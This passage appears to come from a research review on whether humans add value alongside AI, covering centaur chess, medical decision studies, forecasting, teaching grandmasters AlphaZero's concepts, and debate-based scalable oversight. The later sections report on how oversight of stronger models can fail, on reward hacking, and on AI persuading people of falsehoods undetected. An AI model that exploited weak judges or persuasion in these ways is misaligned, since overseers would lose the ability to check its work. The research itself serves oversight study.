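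Differences in hardware also make it harder to judge how much the person contributed. Edwards had two servers that could together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he partly credits his win over Lobanov to Russian players' difficulty in getting comparable machines. Morrow's success with a ten-year-old computer is better evidence that the person's work mattered, at least in 2018.

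Edwards is less confident in a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He says he made his opening discoveries before the arrival of engines based on neural networks, which learn to judge positions from very large numbers of games. Against these newer engines, he writes, people's main remaining hope may be to exploit small advantages by manoeuvring slowly in positions where the pawns are locked together. His main evidence for this is the game he drew with Osipov.

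### The case that people add nothing

Some players think humans no longer contribute anything. In *ELO rating*, a discussion thread on the chess site Lichess, one contributor claimed that the 33rd world correspondence championship final, which began in 2022, had produced 126 draws and no wins. The claim that there were no wins is wrong or out of date, because ICCF lists a 1–0 game between Dronov and Olaf Hesse in that final. That result could reflect a mistake, a withdrawal or a missed deadline, so it doesn't show that human skill still matters.

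The same contributor reported 136 draws and one win in a 2024 candidates' tournament, the stage before the final. The loser of that game had played a move outside the engine's top five suggestions. Another contributor cited a win in a qualifying event as proof that there was still room for better play. Someone replied that the losing player had made a blunder that even a weak engine detects almost at once. That player had the authority to choose the move and apparently overruled a correct machine.

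It is very hard for a chess player to gain anything by overruling an engine, because the engine almost never makes a mistake that an opponent can punish. A player who follows the engine on every move will draw nearly all their games, and one ill-judged departure from it can lose more than years of careful research are likely to gain.

### Why draws don't settle the question

We should expect a draw when both sides play well, whoever chooses the moves. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes the first world champion, Wilhelm Steinitz, writing that experts already agreed a game ought to end in a draw "by proper play on both sides". Three-quarters of the games in his 1886 title match still had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than a quarter of the slow games did, mainly because modern players make fewer mistakes. Nobody has proved that perfect chess is a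 draw, but if it is, as perfect noughts and crosses is, then a team that plays perfectly can't score better than an engine that also plays perfectly.

The finals also compare centaurs only with other centaurs. If every player adds the same amount to their engine, the results look the same as if nobody added anything. Edwards similarly says that draws are common because all the leading players have learned to work well with their machines. He challenges sceptics who think they could draw by running Stockfish on a laptop to prove it. One contributor to the Lichess thread suggested entering an ICCF event and giving the latest Stockfish three minutes a move, but didn't know anyone willing to do it.

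That experiment would show whether an unassisted engine can avoid losing. Testing whether people add anything would require many games between a centaur and an unassisted engine with the same hardware and thinking time. If the centaur won 3 per cent of them and drew the rest, that would be real synergy, but it would amount to about half a win over the 16 games each player has in a final.

To reveal small differences between engines, the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship choose openings that give White an advantage worth about one pawn, so that a win and a draw are roughly equally likely. Each pair of engines plays the opening twice, swapping colours, and an engine that wins with White and draws with Black has handled the position better. A centaur (a person working with an engine) could play an engine in the same format. But the chosen openings would limit how much the person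 could contribute through opening research, so a full test would also need games from the normal starting position.

A small advantage might still not be worth the human time it takes. Edwards describes the work as a "mammoth investment in human time" and spent more than a decade qualifying for the final. Efficient complementarity requires counting that time. Winning one more game in 33 as a centaur would still make sense as a hobby, but a business probably couldn't justify that much work for so small a gain.

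### What Go players learned

Top Go players normally compete without a program to advise them, so research on Go has concentrated on whether people learn from stronger machines. The turning point came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to judge moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, comparing the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. Human moves improved after programs became superhuman. Players also made new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good than earlier new moves had been.

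The players improved even when they played without the machine, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes people can keep learning from much stronger systems. But we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from understanding. A professional who memorises a program's most common opening moves will score well when a similar program rates her play, even if she can't explain why the moves work. The improvement also doesn't show that a person could help a Go program during a game.

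People may still be able to help by finding errors that a program misses. Researchers discovered weaknesses in top Go programs so serious that an amateur could learn to exploit them and win without a computer's help. But the researchers needed a second program, trained for the purpose, to find those weaknesses.

### How far games resemble other work

Chess and Go have fixed rules and goals, so we can learn little from them about what people add by choosing goals. A correspondence player may risk a loss because a draw won't win the tournament, but an engine could make that choice too once someone gave it the standings.

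Ideas are also unusually easy to check in games. Edwards could suspect that a rejected bishop move was good, play the line forward and use the engine to confirm it, without having to be right about every variation himself. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, players can look up the correct result in complete computer-generated databases. Easy checking helps a weaker partner, whose bad suggestions waste only some computing time. It also helps machines improve without a human partner, because a program that plays against itself gets the result as soon as each game ends.

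Few other decisions can be checked that way. A hospital that changes how it allocates beds may wait years to learn the effects, and it can't go back and try the old policy on the same patients. Suggestions from both people and AI are harder to test there than in chess, and an AI system that has had less chance to learn from its mistakes may make more that a person could find.

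## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

More than a hundred experiments have compared how well people alone, AI alone and people with AI advice do the same task. The tasks range from classifying images to predicting house prices. The results depend heavily on whether the person or the AI performs better alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their initial search found 5,126 papers, and they ended up with 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI in enough detail to compare. Those 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The researchers put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A negative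 g in the table means that people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

| Comparisons included | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People working with AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64). The positive figure for creation tasks, such as writing or making images, comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but there is stronger evidence for the difference between creation and decision tasks.

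In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answers were right 69 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying it every time. The same researchers used the same set-up to test bird identification, again with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and with the AI they were right 90 per cent of the time.

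Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Somebody who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether to trust the AI when it disagrees. That is plausible, but a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, so when the AI was stronger, the weaker judge was usually choosing between the two opinions. We can't infer from this how useful people would be as advisers to an AI that made the final decision. We also know little about giving each party a separate part of the job. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average effect (g = 0.22) is too uncertain to tell whether it helped.

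### Newer studies, and the missing feedback

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same three researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier work. Its averages, 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better party, are similar to the earlier 0.64 and 0.23. The increase in the shortfall may not be real, because the 0.35 rests on 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 when the researchers leave out eight unusual ones. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong.

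In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That supports dividing the work, although experiments that divide it may differ from those that don't in other ways too.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that the design of the experiments partly explains the poor results. They reviewed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether participants had a chance to learn. In a typical study, people saw about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with this feedback. In those conditions, the person and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while without feedback they did worse (g = −0.17). The gap was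 wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

The evidence that feedback helps is weak. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and neither positive average is clearly different from zero. Still, the criticism is fair, because a radiologist who uses the same program for a year will probably learn some weaknesses that a volunteer would probably miss in 30 cases.

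However, what people can learn from feedback depends on how good the AI is. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies and found that participants learned to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. If an AI were right nearly every time, people would have little to learn beyond agreeing with it, and the pair's score would rise towards the AI's own score without passing it.

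### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People can misuse a machine's advice in two ways. They can accept it without the checking it needs, which is called automation bias, or they can override it when it is right. An overall score doesn't show which mistake does more damage.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, calculated from the study's counts. The doctors therefore did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone,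 which is augmentation without synergy.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only the doctor | 48 | 31 |
| Only the AI | 171 | 110 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

Doctors dropped a right answer after seeing wrong advice in 17 cases and failed to take correct advice in 61, so they lost more than three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice. If they had always known whom to believe, they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94 per cent. In 48 cases only the doctors were right, but they lost more right answers by choosing badly in other cases than they gained in these.

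The same reluctance appears in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026). After seeing the AI's suggestions, junior specialists corrected only 35 to 47 per cent of their initial wrong diagnoses, depending on the doctor. Some of those suggestions may also have been wrong, so the doctors may sometimes have been right to reject them.

Explanations can help people tell good advice from bad only if they are more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and many are convincing either way. In the dermatology study, the cited sources served as a kind of explanation. When doctors thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, they took correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when they thought none did. But when the advice was wrong and a source seemed to support it, doctors kept their own right answer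 in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to.

The sources were still informative. The AI was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most of the doctors found support for its answer, and on 66 per cent of the others. A doctor who relied on the sources would do better on average, but would be misled when a wrong answer came with a plausible source. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may also have read its sources more generously.

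The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, neither a standard AI answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice.

Across many tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference, while *AutoAnalysis* links them to larger improvements over people working alone. This may only mean that the explanations led people to defer to an AI that was better than they were.

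### Doctors with AI and AI alone

In an early experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The radiologists also tended to treat those predictions as independent of their own information even though the two were correlated, an error called correlation neglect.

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written diagnostic cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and those with only conventional resources had 74, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

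Two later trials, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found more benefit from AI but still no clear synergy. In Goh's 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it and took longer, but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested the AI both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but the collaboration again did not clearly beat the AI alone. The doctors may still have added something too small for the trials to detect.

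Less experienced people can gain a great deal from AI advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. In one case, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85 per cent of the students with the model identified the disease, and none of those without the model did.

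*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* compared 28 doctors at four levels of experience. Blood specialists did better than the others at first, but there was no detectable difference between the levels after everyone had seen the AI's candidate diagnoses. With seven doctors at each level and five cases, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. But if junior doctors and consultants do get the same score with an AI, that score mostly reflects the AI's ability.

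Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used more realistic problems in *First, do NOHARM*, a study they have since expanded. They based their cases on real messages in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. In April 2026, 101 US doctors each wrote plans for six patients, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions in advance, and plans lost marks for recommending harmful actions or leaving out important ones. The doctors wrote better plans with access to AI, but still scored below the leading AI systems working alone.

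Some doctors made little or no use of the AI. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added everything it suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers to their questions. That suggests the doctors had useful ideas that the AI had not given them. However, their questions were brief. With proper instructions, GPT-5.4 could write a full plan, and the doctors' ideas might have added less to that.

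The extra ideas might also come from another AI model. In the same study, teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, perhaps because the teammates' mistakes overlapped less. A doctor would be worth including only if they caught errors that a second or third AI system missed.

### Forecasting after the 2026 Metaculus Cup

Forecasting competitions ask about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can have memorised the answers. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs such competitions, reported that its professional forecasters were ahead of AI and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems about level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup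 for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

One tournament is weak evidence about whether people or AI systems forecast better. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen compares these results to exhibition matches. He still thinks AI is now close to human performance, mainly because it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also says AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, miss connections that others would make, and can't open some web pages. A human supervisor might correct some of these faults, although the forecaster expects them to diminish.

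The Cup's rankings can't tell us whether the winning AI would have done even better with human help. A standard result in statistics gives the condition for that. Write a for the typical size of the AI's errors, h for the typical size of the person's, and ρ for the correlation between them. If the AI is at least as accurate as the person, giving the person's forecast some weight in an average improves on the AI alone when

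ρ < a/h.

When the AI and the person are equally accurate, a/h is 1, so adding the human forecast helps unless their errors are perfectly correlated. If the AI's errors are half the size of the person's, the correlation has to be below 0.5. Human forecasts should therefore still help a little when AI is about as accurate as people, but the condition becomes stricter as AI improves further.

Combining human and AI forecasts may help only slightly, even when the two are equally accurate. If the correlation is 0.963, as Byun and Wilder found for GPT-5-era models and human forecasters, averaging the two forecasts would reduce the average squared error by just under 2 per cent. At that correlation, human forecasts would stop helping once the AI's typical error was about 4 per cent smaller than people's. A 2 per cent reduction may matter more than it sounds, because much of the error in forecasting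 is unavoidable, just as even a perfect forecaster can't know how a coin will land. The correlation may also be different for the best forecasters and the newest AI systems.

Direct evidence on combining human and AI forecasts is mixed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of AI models to predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked about 79 per cent of pairs of projects correctly, compared with about 60 per cent for the best human forecaster. Combined forecasts did not beat that model. This was a difficult test because the researchers could identify the best model only after the results were in, and most of the human forecasters were managers recruited online, with no forecasting track record.

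*AIA Forecaster* (2025) provides better evidence for combining forecasts. It describes an AI system that matched superforecasters on one benchmark. The system was less accurate than the prices in busy prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but its forecasts added diversity to those prices. The prices therefore reflected information the AI lacked, at least in 2025. It's harder to treat market prices as human forecasts now that AI companies are betting too. The Hindustan Times article reports that one of them, FutureSearch, had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

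*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster can add more than a stronger but redundant one, as in the cue model. This is a reason to include people, but AI developers can use the same principle without them, and some of the best systems already combine models from different companies. A person with local knowledge, such as a resident who has heard that a factory is about to close, could still give a group of models new information.

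### Decisions without an agreed answer

Experiments like these need questions with known answers, and many give the person and the AI the same written information. That removes an advantage people often have in ordinary work. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, notice that she hesitates over a question, and ask another. Written cases may therefore understate what a doctor contributes. But a doctor with a full waiting room may check an AI's advice less carefully than a volunteer in a study.

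Standard forecasting questions also differ from the questions decision-makers face. A council wants to know how hiring more police would change crime, as well as whether crime will fall next year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI had since improved but was probably still behind the top superforecasters.

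An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead. Voters might turn to a party because they already expect a recession, and a recession would then tend to follow its victory even if the party didn't cause it. Researchers can't easily check whether the party caused the recession, because they never see what would have happened if it had lost.

Even with perfect forecasts, people would disagree about what to do. If a new road would save commuters time but destroy a park, an experimenter would have to take a side to mark a council's decision right or wrong.

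Medical studies involve similar but less obvious choices. To score the doctors' plans, Wu and colleagues counted a moderate harm as 8 times as bad as a mild one and a severe harm as 24 times as bad. They chose these weights because the ranking of AI systems stayed stable under them, and they left out financial costs. In one of their cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wants to continue treatment. Their example of a stronger answer is to cancel or hold the next dose and refer her to specialists, while their example of a weaker one is to go ahead with precautions, partly because she wants to. The specialists may well be right about the danger, but a patient who disagreed with the scoring panel about how much danger to accept for a chance of living longer would not be making a medical error.

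## Experiments on understanding and judging work beyond one's own ability

People can often check an answer they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work. If a superintelligent system's answers were all like this, people could verify its work however far it surpassed them.

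### When checking is easier than finding

How easy an answer is to check depends on what it claims. A driver can add up the length of a proposed route through 50 towns in a few minutes, but proving that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the shortest one. A computer program is easy to test but hard to check completely, because it can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to include. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used code and logic puzzles because a computer can mark both. They note that AI lags in creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where answers are harder to verify.

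Long-range policy recommendations are among the hardest answers to check. If an AI system recommended a new way of funding pensions, the main effects would appear in about 40 years, after wages, birth rates and governments had all changed. Experts could check the data and arithmetic now, but they would also have to judge the system's reasoning, which they might not be able to follow.

A person may accept an answer from a stronger system for any of three reasons. They may have *grasped* the idea, so they can explain why it works and apply it to a new case. They may have *checked* the result without grasping it, as mathematicians do when a program verifies every line of a proof they can't follow. Or they may simply *trust* the source, because of its record or because it sounds convincing. These are easy to confuse because the person ends up with the same answer each time.

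### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's ideas used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

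AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. Inside the network, each position becomes a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position further along the direction has more of the concept. To find a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction v such that

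v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the network's numbers in the preferred line and z⁻ for its numbers in a worse one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.) Many directions can satisfy this condition. The researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero and leave out irrelevant information.

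The researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured concepts the program learned late in training. They then filtered the candidate concepts twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions featuring the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

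The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted the main patterns in the network's numbers for each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. The other 98 per cent weren't necessarily beyond human reach, because many may have been familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

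The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after |
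|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages match 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth player improved by one puzzle.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen in one continuation. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. This player had solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept, but solved two of the four new ones.

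The result is encouraging, but *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the version published in PNAS, rightly calls the human study preliminary. Unlike the student network's test, the grandmasters' test had no comparison with random positions, so they may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had got used to this kind of puzzle. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

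Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post by a chess blogger, argues that strong players often spot an idea they already know but reject it because they miss an important move several steps later. If so, the grandmasters' early mistakes may have come from weaker calculation rather than from lacking a concept. Schut and colleagues say that provoking a pawn with a bishop is a familiar idea, and that the possible novelty lies in the queen sacrifice. AlphaZero's solutions may mainly have taught the players to consider moves they would normally dismiss. That would still be useful learning, since they applied it to positions they hadn't seen before.

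### AI systems as teachers

The grandmasters had to learn from fixed examples. Schut and colleagues suggested that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responded. In 2025 Been Kim, who had worked on the AlphaZero study, and several colleagues proposed a more ambitious version for language models, called agentic interpretability. The model would keep track of what the user understood during a conversation and adapt its explanations, as a good teacher does. They did not test the proposal on people. They expected it to be hard to evaluate, because each user's replies would change the explanations. They also thought it less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model might be deceptive.

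Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested a more limited form of teaching. They gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool based on AI systems that had beaten them at persuading members of the public. Over eight hours, the debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

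After the coaching, the debaters made about 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The AI typically wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages of human length at human speed, the coached debaters did as well as the AI. The debaters seem to have learned part of the AI's method but couldn't carry it out fast enough. People may face the same limit with a superintelligence, because learning a machine's ideas doesn't give a person its computing speed.

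### Debates before a weaker judge

People who can't learn to produce a piece of work may still be able to judge it with help. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Its proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can identify the true answer without being able to work it out alone. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer.

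In the influential paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When judges heard from a single consultant instead, stronger consultants made them less accurate, because judges agreed with stronger consultants more often even when the consultants were wrong.

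Debate has an advantage when the judge can't see the source text, because either debater can win a point by quoting a decisive passage. A person facing a superintelligence might have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer without help.

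Experiments from 2026 had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary people on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic.

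Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, a statistically significant improvement. It fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards. That final score is unimpressive for a choice between two answers, since it is within the range that random guessing would often produce. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve.

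When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Confidence was a fairly useful guide to whether an answer was right. When people were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate, they were right three-quarters of the time, though only about 28 per cent of the judgements reached that level. A human panel might therefore give useful verdicts on some questions and decline to decide the rest.

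Debate was less reliable with AI judges. In the same study, without any beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such differences. They had one AI propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and a second AI criticise it, while a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, even when the gap in ability was large. In one of those three, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 per cent. In the pairings where the critic helped, the judge became less likely to accept wrong solutions.

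In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less itself once a critic was present, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. A debate can thus help a judge check an answer, or give the judge another source to trust. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two factors from those of general differences in ability. They also found that a single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange, so the back-and-forth may matter less than an independent look at the answer.

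Weak judges may do better with formats other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. This beat debate by 6.3 per cent for the weakest AI judge, but did slightly worse for two stronger judges. A consensus may be easier to follow, but it gives no protection if both systems make the same mistake. Debate can also be used in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), it made AI systems less prone to exploit flaws in how an AI judge scores their answers.

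A debate that works with today's models could still fail with much more capable ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied AI judges in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They estimated that oversight by debate would succeed about 52 per cent of the time when the overseen system was 400 points ahead of its overseer on a chess-style rating scale, and less often for stronger systems. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead would expect to score about 91 per cent. The estimate extrapolates from models current in early 2025, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

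### Judging an AI that is usually right

In most debate experiments, the right and wrong answers are equally likely to have an advocate. In practice, people usually know which answer a system favours and that the system is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic situation with 192 people and language models that are now old. Each person answered four difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

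The participants were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after talking to the AI. The AI was right on 75 per cent of the questions when asked directly, so this is another case of augmentation without synergy. Showing participants the AI's arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no clear benefit overall.

The AI's direct answer was wrong on one question per participant, 192 in all, and participants still chose correctly on 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies to several questions, or both. People can therefore sometimes catch a stronger system's mistakes by cross-examining it. But this depends on the system's answers containing inconsistencies that people can spot, and a superintelligence's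 answers might contain very few.

An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results, with people who talked to an AI outperforming both the AI and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that the participants' own knowledge had probably contributed. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to be right. Participants may have done best by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't, a strategy that works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

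### Persuasion and the feeling of understanding

A system that can explain its work well may also be good at persuading people of things that aren't true. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades people in four experiments involving 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated the proposal again. As a baseline, other participants had a neutral conversation on a non-political topic.

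The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral conversation did. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the baseline, and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

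Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. One conversation with a persuasive AI therefore seems unlikely to change most people's views for long, though people who consult an AI every day might be affected more.

The findings about accuracy are more worrying than the change in opinions for anyone relying on an AI's explanations. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the factual claims in the conversations. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Their sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

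How informed participants felt depended partly on how much the AI wrote. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. They may well have learned less, since the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The study didn't test how well people understood the policies afterwards, so it shows only that feeling informed is a poor guide to whether the information was true.

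*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared arguments for true and false claims. AI was more persuasive than humans overall, but arguing for the truth helped it less than it helped human persuaders. When participants had little confidence in their own view, AI argued for falsehoods as successfully as for truths. Falsehoods did relatively worse when participants were already confident of the truth. This offers little protection to people judging superhuman work, who will often start without a well-founded view. Confidence can also be misplaced. About 45 per cent of participants' initial answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

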